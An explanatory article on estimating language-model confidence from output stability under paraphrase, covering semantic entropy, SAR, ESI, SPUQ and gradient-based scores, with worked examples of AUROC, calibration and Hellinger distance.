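# Output stability under meaning-preserving input changes as a sign of language model confidence, and the choice of representation for measuring it

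## Confidence, correctness and stability: the basics

A language model's confidence score for an answer is a number that should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. One family of scores is based on the idea that rewording a question should not change the answer much if the model can answer it reliably. Rewording is one kind of meaning-preserving change, which alters the input but not the right answer. Stability is how little the model's output distribution (the probabilities it gives to the possible answers) shifts under such changes. Researchers measure it by rewording the prompt, by perturbing the model's internal vectors, or by calculating how steeply the answer's probability changes as those vectors change.

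Suppose a user asks three models the same question in three ways: "In which country was Marie Curie born?", "What was Marie Curie's country of birth?" and "Marie Curie was a native of which country?" Model A answers Poland each time, while Model B answers Poland, then France, then Germany. It seems sensible to trust Model A more than Model B. But a model can be stable and still wrong, like Model C, which answers France all three times.

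It is an open question whether agreement across wordings indicates correctness, or only that the model is consistent with itself. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most current methods measure internal consistency and cannot detect stable wrong answers. Measuring agreement also requires choosing a representation to define "same meaning". One can compare two texts word by word or compare vectors that represent them, and there are many vectors to choose from.

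Real models behave like Model B fairly often. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a language model paraphrase questions from four question sets, discarded paraphrases that failed either of two meaning checks, and gave the rest to 13 models. They switched off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording. Paraphrasing changed the correctness label of up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. Most of this variation doesn't show up in average accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only 2.3 points when each question was scored by the majority result across wordings instead of the result for the original wording, yet 40% of its paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. On the factual questions, these figures probably understate how much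 the answers vary, because the graders used only three labels (correct, incorrect, not attempted), so three different wrong answers count as agreement.

Stronger models seem to change their answers less when questions are paraphrased. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead the answering model to a wrong answer. They counted only questions that the answering model had first answered correctly. On PopQA, another factual dataset, at least one of five such paraphrases led to a wrong answer for 82% of the questions with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and 18% with GPT-5, the most accurate model they tested. Ordinary paraphrases, which aren't written to cause errors, presumably cause fewer.

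### From a prompt to a probability

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, its token embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, each layer does two things at every token position. Attention brings in information from that position and the earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. Both add to the vector that is already there:

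new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

A hidden state is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a matrix to get one number for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into next-token probabilities that add up to 1.

To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (usually after some adjustment), so the answer can vary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

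Choosing a representation is hard because a model produces many vectors for each prompt. A prompt of 12 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 12 token embeddings and 384 hidden states. A rewording of 9 tokens produces 9 and 288, and its positions do not line up with those of the original. Comparing the "meaning" of the two prompts inside the model requires picking a layer, and then either picking a position or averaging over several. It also requires white-box access to the model's internal vectors and gradients, which companies that sell models through an interface usually do not give. The alternative is a sentence embedding, a single vector for a whole text that normally comes from a separate model trained to place similar meanings close together. A sentence embedding is easier to obtain, but it reflects how the separate model represents the text, which may differ from how the answering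 model does.

### Why answers scatter

A model may spread its probability over several answers because it lacks knowledge or because the question has several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin. If a model spreads its probability over insulin, cortisol and dopamine, it has failed to learn something, and its uncertainty is epistemic. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several right answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas, so even a perfectly informed model may spread its probability over them. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from the question itself.

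They put the distinction into a formula. Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's. Then

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, measures that distribution's spread and represents the aleatoric part. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and represents the epistemic part. When only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the formula reduces to −log p(right answer). If that answer is insulin, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11 (using natural logarithms), and a model that gives it 0.1 has 2.30.

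When a question has several right answers, a model with lower output entropy can have higher epistemic uncertainty. One of their test questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. From counts of how often the facts occur together in text, they estimate the true distribution as 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, which has an entropy of 0.63. A model with exactly these probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty, though a third of its sampled answers will be Anna. If another model gives Elsa 0.98 and Anna 0.02, its output entropy is only 0.10, so it looks much surer, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.67.

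That result is a little odd, since the model that nearly always answers Elsa is also nearly always right. The definition concerns whether the model has learned the whole distribution, which doesn't matter to a user who wants one acceptable answer. Most of the experiments on confidence scores test whether a particular answer is correct, which is what that user wants to know.

### Testing a score against graded answers

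In the standard test, researchers give the model questions with known answers, grade its responses, and check whether the score separates the right ones from the wrong ones. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical set-up. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, and the researchers grade it. They then sample five or ten answers from the model and calculate the score from those.

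Grading free text takes some judgement because a right answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Poland" or "She was born in Poland". Duan and colleagues accept an answer if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, is above 0.5. Others ask a second language model to judge. Liang and colleagues point out that papers often leave their grading rule implicit, so researchers compare results based on different notions of correctness. Because of this, a difference of a point or two between two papers' results means little.

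The same question sets turn up again and again:

- TriviaQA consists of questions by trivia enthusiasts, such as the one about Marie Curie.
- SciQ consists of crowdsourced science questions.
- Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into Google's search engine.
- CoQA has more than 127,000 questions in the form of conversations, each with a passage of text that supplies the context.
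- AmbigQA extends Natural Questions, and for each ambiguous question it gives a rewritten question and an answer for every reading, as *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes.
- TruthfulQA asks about matters on which many people hold a false belief, so a model that has absorbed common opinion may repeat the error.

How well an uncertainty score predicts errors depends partly on how many of the test questions are ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that uncertainty scores track errors well on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. They also report that more than half of the natural queries behind AmbigQA are ambiguous, against about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA. The same score can therefore do well on TriviaQA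 and badly on AmbigQA.

### Ranking and calibration

The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a model has answered six questions:

| Answer | Confidence score | Grade |
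| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | right |
| 2 | 0.85 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.80 | right |
| 4 | 0.60 | right |
| 5 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.20 | wrong |

Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. Answer 1 scores higher than all three wrong answers, which gives 3 pairs in the correct order. Answers 3 and 4 each score higher than answers 5 and 6 but lower than answer 2, which gives 2 pairs each. The total is 7 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. For scores that measure uncertainty, a pair is in the correct order when the right answer scores lower.

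Calibration, a different property, is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If the three right answers had scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the three wrong ones 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, because every right answer would score higher than every wrong one. But the average confidence would be 0.965, with only half of the answers right. A user who accepted everything above 0.9 would accept all three errors. A cutoff between 0.96 and 0.97 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones, but finding it requires graded answers. Conversely, a score of 0.5 for all six answers would match the rate of correct answers exactly but have an AUROC of 0.5, because it doesn't rank them.

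Many stability scores are not probabilities. A similarity between two vectors, or a slope, doesn't naturally translate to "80% likely to be right", so researchers tend to report only how well it ranks answers. This is common across the field. Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that test a score against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. Some papers call a good ranking "calibration", so it is worth checking which of the two a paper measured.

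### Two sampling baselines: semantic entropy and SAR

Semantic entropy and SAR are two common baselines for new confidence scores. Both keep the prompt fixed and measure how much sampled answers differ, whereas stability methods change the input.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to account for the many ways of wording one answer. If a model's probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the model is uncertain only about wording. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment checks this. A group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities. In the paper's example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities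 of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when they are treated as three separate answers and 0.33 when the two forms of Paris are grouped.

Where token probabilities are not available, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, note that one can use the share of samples in each group. Say that ten sampled answers about Marie Curie fall into three groups, with seven for Poland, two for France and one for Germany. The semantic entropy is

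−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

An even split among three groups would give the maximum, 1.10. Ten answers of Poland would give 0, and so would ten answers of France, so semantic entropy, like stability, can't show whether Model C's answers are correct.

The grouping step has its own weaknesses. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that the entailment model was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, but those answers are mostly short. For sentences averaging more than 20 tokens, Duan and colleagues judged about 37% of the entailment decisions undesirable. Grouping also ignores degrees of similarity. As Nikitin and colleagues observe, it treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house".

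Semantic entropy is also less reliable when questions have several valid answers or are too vague. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested it and 15 other methods on 539 questions, each in a version with one valid answer, a version with several, and a version too vague to answer without clarification. It used the prediction rejection ratio, a ranking measure on which 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions, 0.43 on those with several valid answers, and 0.44 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. The two drops have opposite causes. When asked for an example of a desert animal, a model may divide its probability among many good answers and look uncertain. When asked a vague question, it tends to settle on one reading and answer consistently, so it looks confident when it should have asked what the user meant.

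Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), a method by Duan and colleagues, weights each token's uncertainty by its relevance, because some tokens carry most of an answer's meaning. For example, if a model is asked for the name of the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object", then "density" matters and "of" hardly does. To find a token's relevance, SAR deletes the token and uses a separate sentence-similarity model to measure how far the similarity between the full and the shortened text drops. It then rescales the relevances to add up to 1 and uses them to weight each token's uncertainty, −log p.

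Suppose, for illustration, that the four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The unweighted average of −log p is 0.66, and "of" alone accounts for 61% of the total. If the relevances are 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.22. By this measure the answer looks fairly certain, which seems right because the model gave the most relevant word a probability of 0.9.

SAR also applies a second weighting, to whole answers. It raises the probability of each sampled answer by an amount that depends on how similar the answer is to the other samples and how probable those samples are. An answer that resembles other likely answers therefore gets a lower uncertainty. This is similar to the grouping in semantic entropy, but it uses degrees of similarity instead of judging whether two answers mean the same thing or not. The final score is the average uncertainty over all the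 samples.

On TriviaQA and SciQ, with four instruction-tuned models and five samples per question, SAR had an average AUROC of 0.724, against 0.653 for semantic entropy. Most of the gain came from weighting whole answers, which reached 0.727 without the token weights. The token weights alone reached 0.678, barely above the 0.675 of plain entropy, which makes no adjustment for meaning. Semantic entropy did worse than plain entropy here, although Kuhn and colleagues had found the opposite on TriviaQA with an older model. The different models and a stricter grading rule may explain this. Either way, a method that beats semantic entropy in one set-up has not necessarily beaten a strong baseline.

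SAR's results also give an early indication of how much the choice of representation can matter. With OPT-13b as the answering model, SAR's AUROC was 0.753 when a model trained for sentence similarity compared the texts, and 0.733 when OPT-13b compared them itself. Duan and colleagues attribute the difference to general language models not being built to judge sentence similarity.

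## Theory: why a stable output might mean a correct answer

The theoretical case for stability starts from the claim that people's answers to a question depend on its meaning, not its wording. A model that had learned to answer as people do would give the same answers to every paraphrase. If its answers change, it must be relying partly on something other than meaning. Turning this idea into a formula takes several approximations, and whether stability indicates correctness depends largely on one of them.

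### The causal argument

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ESI*, give the fullest version of the argument. They draw a conversation as a causal diagram. A speaker puts an intended meaning into words, and the choice of words also depends on the speaker's vocabulary, grammar, habits and biases. The responder interprets the text, decides what to reply, and words the reply according to their own habits.

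Questions and replies are linked in two ways. The first link is causal, because a person infers a meaning from the question and replies to that meaning. The second is a correlation that arises because speakers of one language share habits, so certain phrasings tend to appear near certain replies without causing them. Training rewards a model for using any correlation that helps it predict text, so the model may learn either link.

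Paraphrasing can tell them apart. Suppose a model has never properly learned where Marie Curie was born, but its training text often had "Curie" near "Paris" and "native of" near "Poland". It may answer France to one wording and Poland to another. A model that works from the meaning has no reason to switch. Li and colleagues therefore measure a model's uncertainty about a prompt x by how much its output changes, on average, over paraphrases x′:

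uncertainty(x) = average over x′ of [change in output from x to x′]

The premise holds better for the content of a reply than for its style. People who ask in slang often get slang back, so even a model that had learned human conversation perfectly would shift its token probabilities when a paraphrase changed the register. A score that compares token probabilities would count this shift as uncertainty. The effect is probably small when the answer is only a word or two.

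The argument also assumes that the model gets its correct answers from the meaning of the input. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small model may reach most of its answers, even the correct ones, through surface correlations. Its correct answers might then be about as unstable as its wrong ones. They suggest that the method may need a large, capable model, but they did not test this extensively.

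### From an unknown truth to a comparison of paraphrases

To connect changes in output with error, Li and colleagues start from epistemic uncertainty. They measure it with the same divergence as Tomov and colleagues, but with the model's distribution p and the true distribution p* in reverse order:

KL(p(y|x) ‖ p*(y|x))

Here y is an answer. Reversing the order changes the numbers, but both versions are zero only when the distributions match.

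One wording can mislead, because the model may guess right through a surface correlation. So they average over paraphrases:

average over x′ of KL(p(y|x′) ‖ p*(y|x))

The argument assumes that the true distribution is the same for every paraphrase. The paraphrase therefore appears only on the model's side, and the original prompt can represent every paraphrase on the other side.

p* is unknown, so the theory needs a substitute for it. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem with uncertainty about a model's parameters in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. Many parameter settings may fit the training data, and Bayesian statistics gives each one a posterior probability. They assume that one of these settings is the true one, so a model's expected divergence from the truth is its average divergence from all the candidates,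 weighted by their posterior probabilities. Averaging over the model as well gives the expected pairwise KL divergence. They tested this measure on image classifiers, where the task was to spot unfamiliar or misleading images. It beat the older measure, which compares each candidate with the average of all candidates, in seven of eight comparisons.

Li and colleagues carry the idea over by analogy, with paraphrases in place of parameter settings:

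average over x′ and x″ of KL(p(y|x′) ‖ p(y|x″)) ≈ average over x′ of KL(p(y|x′) ‖ p*(y|x))

The left side no longer contains the truth, but it still covers every possible answer. They make it computable in four steps:

1. They write each answer's probability as a product of token probabilities. This turns the divergence between answers into a sum of divergences between next-token distributions, one for each position.
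2. They use only the greedy answer instead of averaging over all answers.
3. They compare each paraphrase with the original prompt instead of comparing all pairs.
4. They divide by the length of the answer.

In practice, the model answers the original prompt once. It then processes that answer after each paraphrase of the prompt, and the score is the average shift in the answer's token probabilities. The version Li and colleagues recommend also replaces the KL divergence with the Hellinger distance, which is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1.

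They justify steps 2 and 3 as Monte Carlo estimates from a single sample. This is generous, because a Monte Carlo estimate needs a random draw, and the greedy answer and the original prompt are fixed choices. Step 3 does save a lot of computation. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) points out that the computation needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the number of distributions. With ten paraphrases and the original prompt, step 3 reduces the number of comparisons from 110 ordered pairs to ten.

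### What the replacement assumes

The approximation (≈) in the pairwise formula is the weak point, because it holds only if the true distribution resembles a typical member of the set of distributions the model produces under different wordings. This assumption has some support when the distributions come from different parameter settings, because the posterior gives weight to every setting that fits the data. But paraphrases all pass through the same parameters, and if these contain a false belief, the true distribution may not be among the distributions the model produces.

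Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, argue that for any tiny change to a network's parameters, some tiny change to the input has the same effect on the output. Noise in the input could then stand in for uncertainty about the parameters. But the matching input change may not preserve the meaning. They also approximate the posterior by small, even noise around the trained parameters, and expect this to work well when the number of training examples far exceeds the square of the number of parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹, far more than the number of tokens in any training set. Wang and Ji argue that the conditions need not hold strictly, but they tested their method on image classifiers.

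Pairwise divergence has problems even when it compares models with different parameters rather than paraphrases of an input. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that decompositions of this kind behave inconsistently when the posterior is a poor match or the ensemble is finite. A handful of paraphrases is also a small ensemble, so it may have the same problem.

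A formula from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes it clear what a comparison of paraphrases leaves out. For a question with one right answer, it splits a model's average error into bias and variance:

average error = KL(p* ‖ p̄) + average of KL(p̄ ‖ p)

Here p̄ is the average prediction (a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1). The first term, bias, measures how far the average prediction is from the truth, and the second, variance, measures how much individual predictions scatter around that average. The split also works when wording is the thing that varies. Take the three models from the Marie Curie example, and suppose for simplicity that Poland and France are the only possible answers:

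| Model | Probability of Poland in three wordings | Average error | Bias | Variance | Average pairwise divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

A stability score reflects only the last two columns, where Model C ties with Model A. Replacing average error with pairwise divergence works reasonably well for Model B, where the two happen to be fairly close (1.03 and 0.88), but fails completely for Model C.

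### A geometric justification

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) justifies paraphrasing differently. It treats a prompt as a point in space, which the true function f* and the model's function f each map to a single number. The paraphrases of a prompt form a set on which f* is constant, like a contour line on a map. A good model's output should also be constant on this set.

Close to the prompt, the contour is almost flat and at right angles to the gradient of f*, the direction in which the true value rises fastest. Song and colleagues add random noise of variance s² to the prompt, remove the part that points along this gradient, and look at how much the model's output varies. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function by its slope near a point, gives

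variance of f ≈ s² × ‖∇f‖² × sin²θ

where ‖∇f‖ is the model's gradient norm and θ is the angle between the model's gradient and the true one. The variance is zero when the two gradients point the same way.

Suppose a prompt has two coordinates, u for its meaning and v for its wording, and the correct answer depends only on u. Paraphrasing changes only v. If v has variance s² across paraphrases, the output of a model that computes 3u + v has variance s². The output of a model that computes u + 2v has variance 4s², because that model depends more on wording.

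The formula depends on the slopes of the model's output, not on its values. A model that computes 3u + v + 100 therefore gets the same variance as one that computes 3u + v, even though the extra 100 makes its output wrong. A model that computes −3u + v also gets the same variance, although its output falls where it should rise. The variance therefore shows whether a model responds to wording, but not whether it responds correctly to meaning.

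Song and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is too simple to represent a language model's output, and that sampling inputs with exactly the same meaning is hard. In one example, their perturbation algorithm changes a question about a golfer into one about a driver.

### From paraphrases to gradients

If small changes are enough, one can measure stability with a gradient instead of paraphrases. Let h be a hidden state, or several joined together, and suppose the output distribution is constant in a small region around h. Then moving h slightly changes no answer's probability, so the gradient of log p(y|h) with respect to h is zero for every answer y.

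When the distribution isn't constant, the size of the gradient shows how much noise would disturb it. Call the gradient g and add a small random vector e whose components are independent and have variance s². To a first approximation,

log p(y|h + e) ≈ log p(y|h) + g·e

and therefore

variance of log p ≈ s²‖g‖²

If the gradient norm is 5 and s is 0.1, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the answer's probability typically rises or falls by a factor of about 1.6. One backward pass through the model gives g, so this estimate needs no paraphrases or sampled answers. The ICML 2026 paper *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* treats stability as a gradient in this way and introduces a method called SemGrad.

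When the noise is small, the average KL divergence between the distributions at h and h + e is about s²/2 times the probability-weighted average of the squared gradient norm over all answers. A score based on a single answer's gradient uses only one term of that average.

The relation has two weaknesses. Real paraphrases may move a hidden state much further than the approximation allows, and a slope at h doesn't show what happens far away. It also assumes that noise is equally large in every direction, whereas paraphrases presumably move hidden states more in some directions than in others. The general formula is

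variance ≈ gᵀΣg

where the matrix Σ describes how large the changes are in each direction and how they vary together. Equal noise in all directions gives the squared gradient norm. Noise confined to the contour gives Song and colleagues' formula.

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) derive the same relation for noise in a model's parameters, using p instead of log p. They argue that assuming equal noise can be better than using a Σ estimated from unrepresentative data. In a test with a text classifier, a Σ estimated from documents on one topic made the classifier look too certain about that topic. Assuming equal noise preserved the full-data ranking of uncertainties better than any single-topic estimate did (a rank correlation of 0.979, against 0.920 to 0.962). This argument is weaker for hidden states,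 because researchers can write paraphrases and observe which way the hidden states move.

The assumption matters because a gradient norm also counts directions that change the meaning. In the example with two coordinates, the model that computes 3u + v is more stable under paraphrase than the one that computes u + 2v, with a variance of 1 against 4. But its squared gradient norm is 10 against 5, so a gradient score would wrongly rank it as less stable. Its large slope along u isn't a fault, because a model has to respond to meaning. For example, "In which country was Pierre Curie born?" needs a different answer from the same question about Marie.

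Whether a gradient norm measures stability under paraphrase therefore depends on the representation. It works best where every state near h has the same meaning and different questions lie far away. SemGrad looks for such representations by comparing the hidden states of paraphrases with those of unrelated questions. But even in these representations, if the hidden states of paraphrases are almost identical, they cover very little of the space around h, and most of the directions that the gradient norm counts may not correspond to any paraphrase.

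### Why parameter gradients favour questions with one answer

Earlier gradient methods, mostly for classifiers, measured the slope of log p with respect to the model's parameters. According to Wang and Ji, this gradient shows how much the parameters would have to change for the model to represent an input better, so it should be close to zero if the model has already learned the input well.

Their proof assumes that a model has fitted unlimited training data around an input, and that neighbouring inputs share one label. At the best fit, the gradients for all the training examples add up to zero. The shared label makes these gradients nearly the same, so each must be close to zero.

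With several valid answers, only the weighted average vanishes:

sum over y of p*(y) × ∇log p(y) = 0

Suppose people asked to name a medication for type 2 diabetes say metformin 60% of the time and sulfonylureas 40% of the time, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities. Let a single parameter z set the probability of metformin to sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The slope of log p with respect to z is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for metformin and −0.6 for sulfonylureas. The probability-weighted average of the slopes is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. But each slope is nonzero, so the gradient for whichever answer the model gives still indicates uncertainty, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. The slope for an answer is zero only if that answer has all the probability.

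The average gradient can't serve as a score because, when weighted by the model's own probabilities, which always add up to 1, it is zero for every model. Researchers therefore average the lengths of the gradients, which can't cancel. Wang and Ji prove that this average sets an upper limit on how far the output can diverge when small noise is added to the parameters. The limit is loose, since halving the noise halves the limit but cuts the actual divergence to about a quarter.

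Gradients with respect to hidden states avoid the single-answer assumption. According to *SemGrad*, they are close to zero for any model near the true distribution, whether one answer is valid or many. Rewording the diabetes question leaves the 60–40 split unchanged, so if a model has learned the split, its output should barely change when the question's hidden state changes slightly. This argument still requires the true distribution to be stable in every direction that the gradient measures, including directions that don't correspond to any paraphrase.

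### Sensitivity mixed with probability

A small gradient can also mean simply that the model gives its answer a high probability. Take a model with two possible answers and a hidden state that is a single number h. It gives its chosen answer the probability

p = sigmoid(a·h)

where a sets how strongly the output depends on h. The slope of log p with respect to h is a(1 − p).

| a | p | Slope of log p |
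| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same a, but the slope is 50 times smaller in the second, entirely because of the factor 1 − p. The model with a = 0 splits its probability evenly whatever h is, so it gets the best possible score. That is appropriate if both answers are valid, but if only one is, the model is guessing.

Real models have the same mixture in their last layer, where the gradient of log p for a token is that token's row of the output matrix minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. As the token's probability approaches 1, the average approaches that token's row and the gradient shrinks to zero.

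This means a gradient score could predict correct answers without measuring stability, since the answer's probability alone predicts them to some extent. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in image classifiers, where the task was to detect images unlike the training data. It showed that two gradient scores for the last layer's parameters are each the product of the size of the vector entering that layer and a function of the output probabilities. For the first score, the function is the sum of p(1 − p) over all classes. In both cases, the function alone did better than the full score, with an average AUROC of 0.933 against 0.925 for the first score and 0.935 against 0.906 for the second.

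Using p instead of log p doesn't remove the problem. In the sigmoid example, the slope of p is a·p(1 − p), which is 0.5 in the first row and again 0.02 in the second. Grünefeld and colleagues use the squared gradient norm of p to measure epistemic uncertainty and p(1 − p) to measure aleatoric uncertainty, so the two overlap. On TruthfulQA, their combined score had the highest average AUROC of the methods they compared, though only 0.63, and on TriviaQA it was close to chance. A fair test of any gradient score should include the answer's probability as a baseline.

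### Necessary for an ideal model, not sufficient for a correct answer

If the true distribution is the same for every wording of a question, a model that matches it for every wording must have a stable output. An unstable model must therefore be wrong about at least one wording.

The size of the instability sets a minimum for the error. If a model's distributions for two wordings are a Hellinger distance D apart, at least one of them must be D/2 or more from the truth, because the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Model B gives Poland a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.1 in the other, which is a distance of 0.63. Whatever the right answer is, at least one of these distributions is about 0.32 or more from the truth.

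Stability doesn't limit how far a model's distributions can be from the truth. Model C's distributions are identical, so the minimum distance is zero, but the actual distance is 0.88. Its answer may depend entirely on the meaning of the question, as the causal argument requires, and still be wrong because the model has learned something false. A model can also answer correctly without being stable. If its probability for Poland varies between 0.95 and 0.6, its distribution is unstable, but greedy decoding gives the right answer every time.

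In one setting, researchers can detect a stable error without knowing the right answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability judgements obey the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event equals the sum of the probabilities of all the separate ways it can occur. The researchers ask for some of the judgements in three wordings and model each departure from the law as a persistent part plus noise from the wording. They can identify the persistent part because they know the departure should be zero. No such rule applies to a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, so comparing wordings reveals only the noise.

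How strongly a stable answer indicates correctness then depends on how often wrong answers are stable. Many should be unstable under the causal argument, because a model without the relevant knowledge falls back on cues that vary with the wording. This doesn't apply when the training text often repeats an error. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and 63 of those answers are stable. If 10 of its 30 wrong answers are also stable, a stable answer is right 86% of the time. If 24 of them are, a stable answer is right 72% of the time, barely above the model's 70% accuracy across all questions.

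## Experiments that reword the question

The most direct test of stability is to ask a question in several wordings and compare the answers. Li and colleagues cite an early version from 2023, in which Jiang and colleagues combined a model's probabilities for the four options of a multiple-choice question across altered prompts. Free-text answers are harder to compare because their wording varies.

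Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, dealt with this by measuring how similar the answers are as texts. (SPUQ is short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification".) ChatGPT writes several paraphrases of a question, and the model under test answers the original and each paraphrase. The score is a weighted average:

confidence = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here y₀ is the answer to the original question, yᵢ is the answer to paraphrase i, and s is the similarity between the two answers, from 0 to 1. The weight wᵢ is the similarity between paraphrase i and the original question, so less similar paraphrases count for less.

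In one of their examples, GPT-3 answered No to "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?", with a likelihood of 92%. Jay-Z is 17 years older, so the answer is wrong. Asking again in the same words would mostly produce No again. But across four paraphrases the model answered Yes twice and No twice, which gives a confidence of 0.50. Each of those four answers had a likelihood of at least 83%, so the model would have appeared confident on any single prompt.

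Gao and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. Across five models and four question sets, SPUQ cut the error by about half on average compared with the baselines. On a summarisation dataset, the error for GPT-3 fell from 0.39 with ordinary sampling to 0.21 with SPUQ.

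Only part of this gain comes from rewording. SPUQ can also change the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and the combination of changes is tuned on 30 graded examples. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, all five tuning runs resulted in a higher temperature. Two of them had the same large increase, one with paraphrases and the other with meaningless additions such as extra punctuation. Their calibration errors were 0.102 and 0.103, so paraphrasing had no advantage here. Across all the tests, paraphrasing gave the best calibration of the three kinds of prompt change slightly more than half the time.

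A few months later, *Just rephrase it!* (Yang and Chen, 2024) also estimated confidence from the similarity of answers to rephrased questions, and reported better calibration than its baseline. Yang and Chen wanted a method that people could apply by hand to a commercial chatbot, so they made their rephrasing rules simple enough to memorise.

### Keeping the answer fixed: ESI

Comparing finished answers misses any shift in probability too small to change the answer. ESI, which Li and colleagues derived from their causal argument, detects such shifts by keeping the model's original answer fixed and comparing the answer's token probabilities before and after a change to the question. At each position in the answer, ESI measures the distance between the old and new next-token distributions and multiplies it by a weight. The score is the average of these weighted distances over all positions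 and altered questions.

The distance is the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Suppose only three tokens are possible at the first position of the answer:

| Token | Original wording, p | New wording, q | (√p − √q)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0417 |
| France | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0675 |
| Germany | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.109. Half of that is 0.055, and the square root of 0.055 is 0.23. The result can range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

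Language model vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most with a probability close to zero, so ESI keeps only the 100 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Keeping only 5 to 20 tokens also gives satisfactory results.

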